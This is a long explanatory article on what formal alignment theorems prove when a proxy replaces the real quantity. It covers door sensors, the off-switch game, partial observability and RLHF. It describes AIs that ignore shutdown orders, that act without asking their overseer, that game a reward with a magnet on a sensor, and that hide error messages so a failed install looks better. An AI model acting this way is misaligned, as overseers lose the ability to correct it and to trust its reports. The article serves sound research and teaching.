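# What formal AI alignment results prove when a convenient quantity stands in for the real one

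## What a theorem about AI safety says, and where substitutions enter

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users want, and to keep them from causing serious harm. Much of the work is experimental. Researchers train a system, test it and look for failures. A smaller part is formal. Researchers describe an AI system and its surroundings as mathematical objects, define safe behaviour for those objects, and try to prove a theorem. This approach is attractive because a theorem covers every case that satisfies its premises, including cases nobody thought to test. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions", and adds that current methods cannot yet give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most capable systems.

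A theorem's assumptions deserve as much attention as its guarantee. A theorem has the form "if these premises hold, this follows", and both the premises and the conclusion concern mathematical objects. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes keeping an AI in a sandbox and giving it the objective of breaking out and pressing a button that triggers a shutdown, so that a system with worrying abilities reveals itself early. Its informal theorem concludes that humanity will never create an AI with dangerous capabilities if the designers anticipated every dangerous capability when they built the sandbox, capabilities do not leap past the warning stage, the AI presses the button as soon as it can, and people then stop building stronger systems. The paper itself calls these assumptions rather strong. A reader can accept the reasoning and still doubt that developers would stop.

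According to a sensible rule of thumb in the forum discussion *why theorems a brief defence*, a theorem of the form "X implies this system is safe" is most useful when X is much more believable than the system's safety was beforehand. The fourth premise does poorly by that standard, because predicting that every developer will stop is about as hard as predicting that nobody will build a dangerous AI.

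### The robot and the door sensor

A simple example is a robot arm in a factory cell that people enter through a door. A sensor on the door frame reads either "open" or "closed", and a two-line control program keeps the robot still when the sensor reads "open" and runs it when the sensor reads "closed". By reading the program, an engineer correctly proves that the robot never moves while the sensor reads "open".

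The people who enter the cell want to know whether the robot ever moves while the door itself is open. The engineer has made a **substitution**, replacing a quantity one cares about in a formal result with another that is easier to define, compute or reason about. The **intended claim** is what the reader wants to be true of the real system, here that the robot never moves while the door is open. The **proved claim** is what the theorem establishes about the quantities in it, here that the robot never moves while the sensor reads "open". A **transfer condition** is a further premise that, together with the proved claim, implies the intended claim, here that the sensor reads "open" whenever the door is open.

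That premise completes the argument, because an open door gives the reading "open", and that reading keeps the robot still. The premise only has to hold in one direction, since a sensor that sometimes reads "open" when the door is closed reduces the factory's output but hurts nobody. Whether it holds depends on magnets, wiring and dust, which checking the proof can't test. If the sensor takes half a second to register a change, the premise fails for half a second every time somebody walks in. The example also contains a second substitution, because the program only issues a *command* to stay still, and a heavy arm keeps swinging for a moment after the command.

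*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) lists the general conditions under which an accepted safety proof guarantees that a deployed system is safe. The proof checker must accept only genuine proofs, and its mathematical theory must be consistent. The formal definition of safety must capture what people mean by safety, and the model must match the deployed machine. The proof itself establishes none of these conditions. For the robot, the checker and the theory are beyond serious doubt, so the whole difficulty is in defining safety correctly and matching the model to the machine.

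### The standard vocabulary

Most alignment theorems describe such situations in more detail. The *state* is the full situation of the world at a given moment, including whether the door is open, where the arm is, and whether somebody is standing inside. An *observation* is the part of the state that a given party sees, such as the sensor reading. A *policy* is a rule, such as the two-line program, that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. A *reward* is a number that scores a step. For example, the robot might earn 1 for each part it finishes and −100 for moving while the door is open.

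A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that earlier history makes no further difference. In an MDP the agent knows the state when it acts. Under *partial observability* it has only observations, whose probabilities depend on the hidden state, and the best it can do is hold a *belief*, which is a probability for each state given everything observed so far.

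Suppose the door is open a tenth of the time, and the sensor misses an open door once in a hundred readings but never errs the other way. After the reading "closed", the probability that the door is open is

0.1 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 1) = 1/901.

The *expectation* of a quantity is its probability-weighted average over the possible outcomes. The expected reward of moving is (900/901) × 1 + (1/901) × (−100), or about 0.89, and the expected reward of staying still is 0, so a policy that maximises expected reward moves. The *realization* is the one outcome that occurs. If the robot moves, this is either a finished part, with a reward of 1, or an arm in motion with the door open, with a reward of −100.

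For long runs, theorists usually multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ to the power t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 called the *discount factor*. This keeps the total finite when the process never ends. It also reduces the weight of distant harm. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 100 points fifty steps from now counts as about half a point.

Many alignment theorems also include a human who makes choices, such as a supervisor with a stop button. Two models of that person are common. A *perfectly rational* chooser always takes the option with the highest expected reward. A *Boltzmann-rational* chooser takes better options more often, but not always. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × reward), where β, the rationality parameter, is zero or more. If pressing the button is worth one unit more than leaving it alone, the supervisor presses it 50% of the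 time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and about 95% at β = 3. As β grows, the behaviour approaches perfect rationality.

The second model is more lifelike because people under time pressure or faced with two nearly equal options may choose at random, as *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) points out. But it is still a formula standing in for a person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that it describes an inability to optimise the true reward and does not model learning or exploration. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that the usual practice is to treat β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of human feedback.

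Researchers have worked out how much this matters for inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what somebody wants from what they do. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats it as well known that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications. An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), proves that a learner built on the Boltzmann formula still ranks policies correctly if it has the wrong β, but that it tolerates no other departure from the formula.

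### Why theorists substitute

Hidden states make planning hard. If the robot always knew whether the door was open, its policy would be a table with two rows. But the robot has only its sensor, so a fully general policy must specify an action for every possible history of readings, and twenty readings can form more than a million histories.

Researchers who build *shields*, filters that block an agent's unsafe actions, have run into this problem. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) proved a safety theorem for shielded agents that perceive their state without error. But they ran their experiments on a simulated taxiing aircraft that estimates its position from camera images, and noted that the theorem is "not applicable" to such systems. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026)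 tried to extend this kind of shield to an agent with unreliable perception. They found that tracking exactly which beliefs fit the observations is intractable, because the number of worst cases grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Expectations can also be added across moments, but the probability of ever failing can't be calculated that way. Suppose two factories each have a hundred moments when the door is open. In the first, the sensor misses each open door with probability 1%, independently of the other times. In the second, there is a 1% chance that the sensor is dead all day and reads "closed" throughout, and otherwise it is perfect. The expected number of wrong moves is one in both factories, which is the probability of a wrong move at a single moment multiplied by a hundred. The probability that the robot *ever* moves with the door open is 63% in the first factory and 1%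 in the second. Calculating these probabilities requires knowing how the failures depend on each other, and often nobody knows that.

A limit on the risk at each step can be used to bound the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state during a run, but the bound weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. Scarbro and colleagues prove that if a shield tolerates a risk of λ at each step, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)^n. With λ = 0.1, the strictest value in their experiments, the bound is 96% for thirty steps.

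Finally, the true model is unknown. The engineer has to estimate the sensor's miss rate from a limited number of trials, and dust or a new door frame may change the rate afterwards. A proof about probabilities requires values for them, so it uses the estimated ones.

These pressures lead to the three main substitutions in alignment theory. The overseer is assumed to know what the AI knows, an expected loss replaces what actually happens, and an estimated world replaces the real one.

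Simplifying in this way is legitimate, and physicists do it constantly. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom held the nucleus at rest and ignored relativity to make the calculation manageable. Philosophers of science disagree about whether such simplifications must afterwards be checked by putting the complications back. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, grant the critics that we can never return to the full truth, since all anyone has is other models. They argue that partial checks still justify a model within a limited range, as when Arnold Sommerfeld added relativistic corrections to Bohr's atom and recovered Bohr's results for slow electrons. Partial checks seem the right standard for a transfer condition too. The factory needs only enough of its sensor's physics to establish that an open door produces the reading "open".

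### Errors, approximations and reward gaming

Three other things can go wrong, or look as if they have, and each calls for a different remedy.

If a proof contains an error, the claim it was meant to prove lacks support. Even computer-checked proofs can have this problem. Kang and Kim report that a 2026 release of Lean, a widely used proof-checking program, fixed three faults in the checker, and that an OpenAI agent had used one of them to prove a false statement in two ways. Repairing the checker, or running the proof through an independent one, deals with that kind of error. Neither helps with the robot, whose proof is already correct. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines the same problem in mathematics, where a tool returns a correct formal proof of a statement weaker than the one the mathematician had in mind.

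Substituting one quantity for another also differs from approximating it with a stated error. *Approximation and Idealization* (Norton, 2012) uses "approximation" for an inexact description of the thing itself, and "idealization" for a second system whose properties describe the first one inexactly. A clay brick can stand in for a wooden block if the question is how blocks stack, but not if the question is how they float. The sensor reading stands in for the door in the same way. "The sensor misses at most 1% of open doors" is an approximation, because it relates the reading to the door and bounds the error.

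Scarbro and Mangal estimate an interval for each perception error rate from labelled data, then build a shield that allows an action only if it meets a safety threshold under every belief compatible with the intervals. They guarantee, with a chosen confidence, that the intervals contain the true error rates. If they do, the agent stays safe for the whole run with at least a calculable probability. This guarantee is weak on their twenty-step runway-taxiing benchmark, where the strictest threshold they tried, 95% per step, gives 0.95^20, or about 36%. In simulation, with each shield at its lowest-failure setting, the interval shield failed in 25.5% of runs, compared with 35.5% for a shield that relied on a single best estimate. However, the interval shield more often blocked every action and left the agent stuck, in 21.5% of runs compared with 15.5%.

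More data will shrink an approximation error but may not reduce the error caused by a substitution. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) makes this point about machine learning. Standard guarantees there relate a system's score on sampled examples to its expected score under the same measure and the same distribution of cases. If the measure is wrong, a gap between it and the real goal can remain even after all statistical error is eliminated. The paper describes two driving models trained to imitate people. The model that predicts ordinary wide-road driving slightly better may get the better overall score while being far worse in rare hazards.

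Reward gaming, or reward hacking, is something an AI system does, whereas a substitution is a choice the theorist makes. The substitution is there even when the robot runs a two-line program that optimises nothing. Reward gaming can make a substitution fail, however. Suppose the factory trains its robot by rewarding it for parts finished while the sensor reads "closed". Training might then produce a robot that holds a magnet against the sensor. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that exploiting a weak evaluation like this requires no deliberate deception. The robot satisfies the engineer's theorem at every step, because the sensor never reads "open" again, but a transfer condition that held through years of testing with a passive robot fails on the first day with one that has learned to use the magnet.

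## An overseer assumed to know what the AI knows: the off-switch game

A factory that doesn't trust its door sensor could station a supervisor with a stop button beside the robot. The button helps only if the robot leaves it working, and a robot that maximises a fixed objective has a reason to disable it, since it can't finish its task once it is switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed removing that reason by making the robot unsure of what people want. They proved that such a robot does best to leave its off switch alone and let a rational human decide. The proof is correct, but it depends on the human knowing exactly how good or bad the robot's action would be.

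### Why the robot lets the human decide

The game has a human, a robot and one action the robot might take. Let U be the value of that action to the human, positive if it would benefit her and negative if it would harm her. She knows U. The robot moves first and aims to maximise her payoff, but it has only a probability for each possible value of U. Researchers call games of this kind, in which a human and an AI share a payoff that only the human knows, *assistance games* or *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL).

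| Robot's move | Human's reply | Payoff to both |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | none | U |
| Switch itself off | none | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | Allow it | U |
| Propose the action and wait | Switch the robot off | 0 |

A rational human allows the action if U is zero or more, and otherwise switches the robot off. Waiting therefore pays the larger of U and 0, whatever U turns out to be. Acting at once pays U and switching off pays 0, so neither can ever beat waiting, and averaging over the robot's uncertainty preserves the order:

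E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives. Its advantage over acting at once is the probability that the action is harmful multiplied by the average harm when it is, because the human's veto prevents that harm.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, later illustrated this with a hotel booking, and *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through the numbers. An AI assistant considers booking an expensive hotel whose value to its user is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, the user approves with probability 60%, and the average value of an approved booking is 30, so asking is worth 18. If the assistant is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5,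 so the advantage of asking falls from 8 to 0.5.

Uncertainty alone doesn't give the robot a reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the switch went off at random, the robot would never gain by waiting. Waiting helps because the human's choice depends on U and so gives the robot information it lacks.

That reasoning assumes that the human chooses rationally, knows everything that bears on the value of the action, and has the same payoff as the robot. It also assumes that asking doesn't reduce the payoff and that the game ends after one decision. Finally, the robot's *prior*, the probabilities it starts with, must leave it uncertain whether the action is good, since a robot already certain that the action is good gains nothing by asking.

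The off-switch game is meant to show that an AI unsure of our preferences will let us switch it off. The proof concerns a human who decides based on U itself, the actual utility of the AI's action. Real overseers decide based on what they can see, which may leave out the most important fact.

### When the human sees only part of the situation

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) replaces full knowledge with observations. The human and the AI each receive observations that may reveal only part of the state. The other premises stay the same. The problem is to find the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected payoff.

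Their main example is the File Deletion game. A user wants to delete some files, and her AI assistant has obtained code for the job. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the AI knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

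| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Suppose first that the AI always asks. The user then learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0 she faces an even chance of +3 and −5, which averages −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 the average of −1 and +5 is 2, so she agrees. The code runs only in the two version 2.0 cases, so the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

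Suppose the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code then runs on both versions, with payoffs of +3 and −1. When the AI asks about modern code, the user refuses on version 1.0, which avoids the crash and yields 0, and agrees on version 2.0, which yields 5. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. An AI built to maximise this user's payoff will therefore sometimes act without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational and it has exactly her goals.

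The user gives the same answers under both arrangements, so the result doesn't depend on her drawing clever inferences from the AI's questions. The whole improvement comes from the AI bypassing her when the code is legacy code and the version is 1.0. In that case she would have refused a useful action because she couldn't rule out a crash.

If the AI could tell her which type of code it had, she could make every decision herself and run the code only in the +3 and +5 cases, for an expected payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, if the AI can communicate everything it observes, there is an optimal pair of policies in which it always asks. They also show that partial communication can make the AI ask less often. In some games they construct, an AI that can send no messages always asks, while the same AI with a choice of two messages asks arbitrarily rarely, even though the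 expected payoff is higher.

Their Proposition 4.3 gives a condition under which the original theorem carries over. The AI's observations are *redundant* if they add nothing about the state for somebody who already has the human's observations. In that case, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI always asks. The human can make any choice that the AI's information would support, so letting her decide never loses anything. She only has to know at least as much as the AI does about what matters, which is a far weaker condition than knowing the whole state. But this condition is least likely to hold for the systems that cause most concern, which can read a whole codebase while their user reads a summary. The proposition also shows that if the human's observations are redundant, there is an optimal pair in which the AI never asks.

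Propositions 4.9 and 4.11 show that moving part of the way towards the condition, by making the human better informed or the AI worse informed, does not always make the AI ask more. For Proposition 4.9, Garber and colleagues use a File Deletion game with three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
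| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, she refuses on both 1.0 and 1.1, since running the code there loses on average, and agrees on 2.0. The AI does best to ask about both types of code, and the expected payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, she does better to agree on 1.1 as well, to gain the 3 from code B. But then asking about code A no longer prevents it from running on 1.1, where it loses 2, and still blocks a gain of 1 on 1.0. So the AI runs code A without asking and asks only about code B, for an expected payoff of 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it asked every time.

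In the second example, an AI fixes bugs for a programmer. She knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the AI knows whether her code has few, some or many bugs. Its fixes always help a novice, but they sometimes introduce new bugs, so their value to an expert is −4 when there are few bugs, −1 when there are some and +2 when there are many. An AI that can tell all three cases apart asks before acting unless there are many bugs. If it can't tell "some" from "many", asking in both cases would give up the expert's gain of 2 to avoid her loss of 1, so it acts without asking in both and asks only when there are few bugs.

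Garber and colleagues also prove that giving either player more information never lowers the payoff in optimal play, though it can make the AI defer more or less often. They leave open whether examples like these are common in practice.

In all of these games, the human is better off on average when the AI sometimes acts without asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a case in which the AI's silence harms the human. A warehouse robot proposes a fast grasp from a high shelf. The grasp would be worth +430 to the operator if the shelf were sound, but the robot's sensors have found a failing bracket, so the grasp is actually worth −840. The operator can't see the bracket. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so she values the grasp at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. If she treats a question from the robot as a formality, she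 will approve the grasp. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would change nothing, so the robot goes ahead without asking.

The accident depends on how she interprets the question. If she knows that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she stops it at once. Tong's robot can only proceed or ask. In the original game, the robot can also switch itself off, which might have prevented the accident too. But designers can control whether a request for approval looks different from routine paperwork, and the example shows that this can matter.

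### A robot with a wrong model of human values

When the AI in Garber and colleagues' games doesn't defer to the human, it is maximising the payoff they share. Garber and colleagues caution that such a payoff may be only the closest numerical approximation to what the human wants. An off switch matters most when that approximation is bad.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies that situation. The human recommends actions and the AI decides whether to follow the recommendation. One plan is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only she knows which, so the plan yields either 2 or −50. A safe alternative yields 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign and the AI values the plan at 2 + 52θ. It then expects the plan to yield 2 or 54, both better than the alternative, so it has no reason to obey a recommendation against the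 plan. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and these contribute −2.5 to the expected payoff. The remaining cases yield at most 2 each, so the expected payoff is negative whatever the human does.

Giving the human a shutdown command changes nothing, because the faulty AI expects to do better by continuing than by obeying. In the original theorem, the robot treats a shutdown as evidence that U is negative. Here, the AI can learn about θ from the human's behaviour, but nothing she does can correct the sign error.

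Hard-coding obedience to the command helps, because the human can then recommend the safe alternative and shut the AI down if it chooses the plan. This gives an expected payoff of 0.9. The problem returns if the AI can reach its goal by a route where the command isn't available. Carey concludes that the theorem is no substitute for a working shutdown button, and recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove.

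A related objection applies even without a programming error. According to Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, an AI that is unsure of its goal has an even better option than deferring: it can learn the goal by observing people, after which it no longer needs them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged a version of this objection. The human's decision is the only source of information about U in their game, and they noted that if there were other sources, the robot might disable its switch, gather the information, and then decide.

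Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange about the objection, between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of this approach. Russell answers that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave the true goal a probability of zero, and that an AI with any doubt left will ask before doing something that might be harmful. Yudkowsky replies that the AI stops asking once it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before certainty. If its rule for learning human values is wrong, it will then pursue the wrong goal and resist correction. They disagree about whether the AI can end up with a mistaken model that no evidence would correct. Carey's example shows that a single sign error can produce such a model. Russell's answer assumes that the true hypothesis is among those the AI considers,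 a condition called *realizability*, and nobody knows how to guarantee it for human values.

### Humans who make mistakes

"The Off-Switch Game" itself relaxes the premise that the human is rational. Its example is a toddler travelling alone to preschool in a self-driving car, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a Boltzmann-rational human and a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve. They find that the robot's incentive to defer grows with its uncertainty about U and with how closely the human's choices track U.

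Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both of those special forms. They show that only five numbers matter: the probability that the action is good, its average value when it is good and when it is bad, and the probability that the human judges correctly in each case. Acting at once beats asking when

P(good) × P(human wrongly blocks a good action) × average gain > P(bad) × P(human rightly blocks a bad action) × average harm.

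For the confident hotel assistant, with a human error rate of ε in both directions, the condition for acting without asking is 0.9 × ε × 45 > 0.1 × (1 − ε) × 5. This holds once ε exceeds about 1.2%, the threshold that Neth reports. The less confident assistant, with values between −40 and 60, keeps asking until the error rate reaches about 31%. Deference is therefore more robust to human error when the AI is less confident.

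Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that this analysis unrealistically represents a mistaken human as trying to minimise her own utility. The arithmetic doesn't depend on that assumption, because with only two options a mistake always means choosing the worse one. They also prove that, when the human is rational within cognitive limits, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about her utility. This makes uncertainty necessary for deference but doesn't show that it is sufficient.

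Neth argues that this change undermines much of the theorem's appeal, which was that designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly because almost any doubt in the prior would lead the robot to defer. Once people can make mistakes, deference depends on how confident the prior is, and a suitable prior is presumably as hard to write down as a suitable objective. Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. With a 2% error rate, the confident assistant would lose nothing by hearing the user's answer if it were free to ignore what she said, but it would book the hotel either way.

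Designers can't solve this problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated the value that a robot creates at different levels of uncertainty and found that it was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence. Beyond that point, the robot deferred more and was less useful.

### Many rounds and costly questions

The last two premises are that the game has a single round and that the robot can ask questions without penalty. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022), a forum analysis, relaxes both. An AI is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In the paper's 100-round game, there are two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The robot proposes the bad action in the first round, and the human tells it to shut down. It would comply in a one-round game, but here 99 rounds remain, and if it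 stays on it can propose the other action. An optimal robot therefore skips the round and ignores the order to shut down.

Letting the human also answer "wait", meaning "don't do that, but stay on", is a small change that fixes this. A robot that receives a shutdown order can then infer that she has no use for it in later rounds either.

The assumption that the human is rational is also less plausible in longer games, because she may have to judge plans that run for many steps. She can keep her answers reliable by approving one simple step at a time, but then the number of questions, and the time she spends answering them, grows with the length of the task. In the hotel example, asking is worth 8 to the unsure assistant and 0.5 to the confident one, so if each question reduced the user's payoff by 1, the confident assistant would stop asking. Freedman and Gleave suggest that an optimal robot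 would probably reject any plan that involves constant questions, and that most users would agree with it, because a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be annoying.

Freedman and Gleave find the way these robots fail somewhat reassuring. In their examples, a robot that disobeys a shutdown order typically pauses or looks for more information, and is unlikely to carry out the proposal that the human has just rejected. They suggest that researchers should perhaps treat corrigibility as a matter of degree. This reassurance doesn't apply to Carey's faulty AI, which goes straight to the outcome worth −50 because, unlike Freedman and Gleave's robots, it misinterprets the human's answers.

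### A simple model and what it supports

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their game "an abstract model" and compare it to the Prisoner's Dilemma. They wanted the simplest game whose qualitative results would generalise, and they left repeated play and misspecified models to future work. Adam Gleave, commenting on the forum analysis, wrote that to the best of his knowledge they never believed that CIRL solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions.

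This defends the paper well, but it is a weaker defence of using the theorem as a guarantee, and Neth reports that Russell regards the result as an important step towards "provably beneficial AI". Neth sees a dilemma for that programme, because assumptions strong enough to prove that an AI always defers may fail for real systems, while assumptions weak enough to hold for them don't prove it.

Under more realistic premises, the explanation of the robot's incentive to defer holds up better than the guarantee that it will. Although a robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing from an off switch, an uncertain one does gain if its overseer knows something it doesn't and it interprets her decisions correctly. That gain can be weighed against her error rate and the cost of her time, as in the hotel example. But under each of these premises, it no longer follows that the robot will *always*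 defer, which matters because an off switch is supposed to work every time.

Some later papers give the AI other reasons to defer. *The Oversight Game* (2025) covers environments with many states and contains the off-switch game as a special case. Its AI defers because of the rewards it has learned and has no built-in uncertainty about human preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) specifies the AI's reward functions directly and shows that a small set of utilities is enough to guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game.

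## Human feedback on what is seen in place of what happened

The AI in the off-switch game aims to maximise its user's payoff from the start. In practice, developers have to teach a system what people want, mostly by collecting people's judgements of its behaviour. If an overseer sees only part of what happened, her limited view affects more than a single decision, because her judgements shape what the system learns to pursue.

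The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People look at pairs of examples of the system's behaviour and choose the one they prefer from each pair. One algorithm fits a reward function that would explain their choices, and a second adjusts the system's policy to maximise that reward. Developers have used RLHF and its variants to train ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and many other language models.

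### What comparisons reveal when the human sees everything

The *return* G of a run is the discounted sum of the rewards along its sequence of states. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational human sees two whole runs, s and s′. She prefers s with probability

σ(β × (G(s) − G(s′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

Each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return. With β = 1, for example, a human who picks run s over run s′ 88% of the time values s two units more. Her choice frequencies therefore determine the return of every run up to a shared constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. With unlimited comparisons, a learner can work out the optimal policy. This follows from a theorem that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

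The proof depends on the human making mistakes, because a perfectly consistent human would reveal only the order of the runs, which may not be enough to identify the best action. Suppose a safe action leads to a run worth 1, and a risky action leads with equal probability to a run worth 0 or to a third run that she prefers to both. The risky action averages 0.75 if the third run is worth 1.5, which makes it worse than the safe action, but it averages 5 if the third run is worth 10. Her order is the same in both cases. A Boltzmann-rational human errs more often when two runs are close in value, so the gap between them can be inferred from her error rate.

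Skalse and colleagues warn that the result relies heavily on the precise form of the noise and on infinite data. The comparisons also provide no information about steps that can't occur in the training environment, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a new environment where those steps are possible.

### When the human sees only observations

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, keep the Boltzmann-rational human but let her see only observations, while the AI still sees the full state. Write O(s) for what she sees of run s. She then holds a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which gives a probability to each run s′ that might have taken place. These can be any probabilities, and the theory doesn't require her to have reached them sensibly. She values what she saw at its expected return under that belief:

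G_obs(s) = the sum over all runs s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′).

Her choices now depend on differences in G_obs, but the RLHF algorithm still treats them as choices between the runs themselves. It converts choice frequencies into differences as before, and so recovers G_obs. Training then produces a policy π that maximises J_obs(π), the expectation of G_obs over the runs that π generates, whereas the human wants a high J(π), the expectation of G. More feedback can't correct this, since the argument already assumes an unlimited supply.

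The proved claim is that training finds the policy whose runs look best to the human evaluator, while the intended claim is that it finds the policy that is best for her. The proved claim transfers to the intended one if every policy that maximises J_obs, which measures how good the runs look to her, also maximises J, which measures how good they are for her.

Lang and colleagues give an example in which the agent fails to learn the best action however the human evaluator answers. The agent chooses between three actions, one of which is bad. The best one occasionally leads to a bad outcome that the evaluator can recognise, and otherwise looks identical to a mediocre one, which never leads to that outcome. She can't distinguish the two in her answers when they look the same. If she favours that appearance, the agent learns the mediocre action, which produces it every time. If she doesn't,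 the agent learns the bad action.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

To classify what goes wrong, Lang and colleagues separate two kinds of error. The overestimation error of a run is G_obs − G if that is positive and zero otherwise, and the underestimation error is G − G_obs if that is positive and zero otherwise. Averaging over the runs of a policy gives E⁺ and E⁻. They then define two failures of a policy relative to a reference policy:

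- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs. It looks better than the reference policy, and the human overestimates it more.
- *Overjustification* means that the policy has a lower E⁻ and a lower J. The human underestimates it less, but it is worse for her.

Overjustification is the less obvious failure, since giving people accurate information is usually good. The paper's example is a doctoral student who meets with an adviser for one hour a week. The student could report on last week's work in fifteen minutes and spend the rest of the hour discussing what to do next, but instead spends the full hour describing the work in detail. The adviser ends up better informed, but most of the hour is wasted.

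Theorem 4.5 assumes *deterministic* observations, meaning a given state always produces the same observation, although several states may share one. If one policy is optimal for J but not for J_obs, and another is optimal for J_obs but not for J, then the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the first.

The proof starts from the identity E⁺ − E⁻ = J_obs − J, which holds for any policy. The policy that RLHF selects has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly optimal one, so its J_obs − J, and therefore its E⁺ − E⁻, is larger. This means that E⁺ is higher, E⁻ is lower, or both. The premise about determinism is needed only for the earlier step of showing that RLHF maximises J_obs. If observations are random, the algorithm receives choice frequencies averaged over everything the human might have seen, and converting them no longer yields G_obs.

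The proof is close to bookkeeping, so the theorem is best read as a classification. It doesn't predict how often RLHF will choose a bad policy or how bad that policy will be, and "deceptive" here doesn't imply intention. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the relationship as an inequality, in which the extra evaluation error in the selected policy's favour is at least as large as the value the human loses. But evaluation error alone doesn't prove that a policy is bad. Lang and colleagues construct cases where the selected policy looks better than it is and is still optimal, and others where it looks worse than it is and a better one was available.

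### Installing software while the user reads a log

Their main example is an agent that installs software for a user who sees only a log. The agent first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 to her. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips, which is worth 10 if the installation works and −5 if it fails. It can also add a suffix to the command to discard error messages. The suffix doesn't change the log of a successful installation, but it removes all trace of a failed one. A hidden failure is worth r less to the user than a visible one.

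When the log mentions only the driver, she can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. Let h be the probability she gives to a hidden failure. With r = 1, two of the paper's settings give these values:

| Policy after the driver | True value, CUDA works 50% of the time | How it looks, h = 0.5 | True value, CUDA works 10% of the time | How it looks, h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
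| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first setting, the agent should install CUDA and log any errors. A run with a visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. A run with a hidden failure is worth −5, but the user sees a log that is equally likely to come from an agent that stopped, so she values it at the average, (1 − 5)/2 = −2. Hiding errors therefore looks better to her, and RLHF selects it, which is an example of deceptive inflation. She overestimates each hidden failure by 3, and failures happen half the time, so her expected overestimate, E⁺, is 1.5, compared with 0 for the honest policy.

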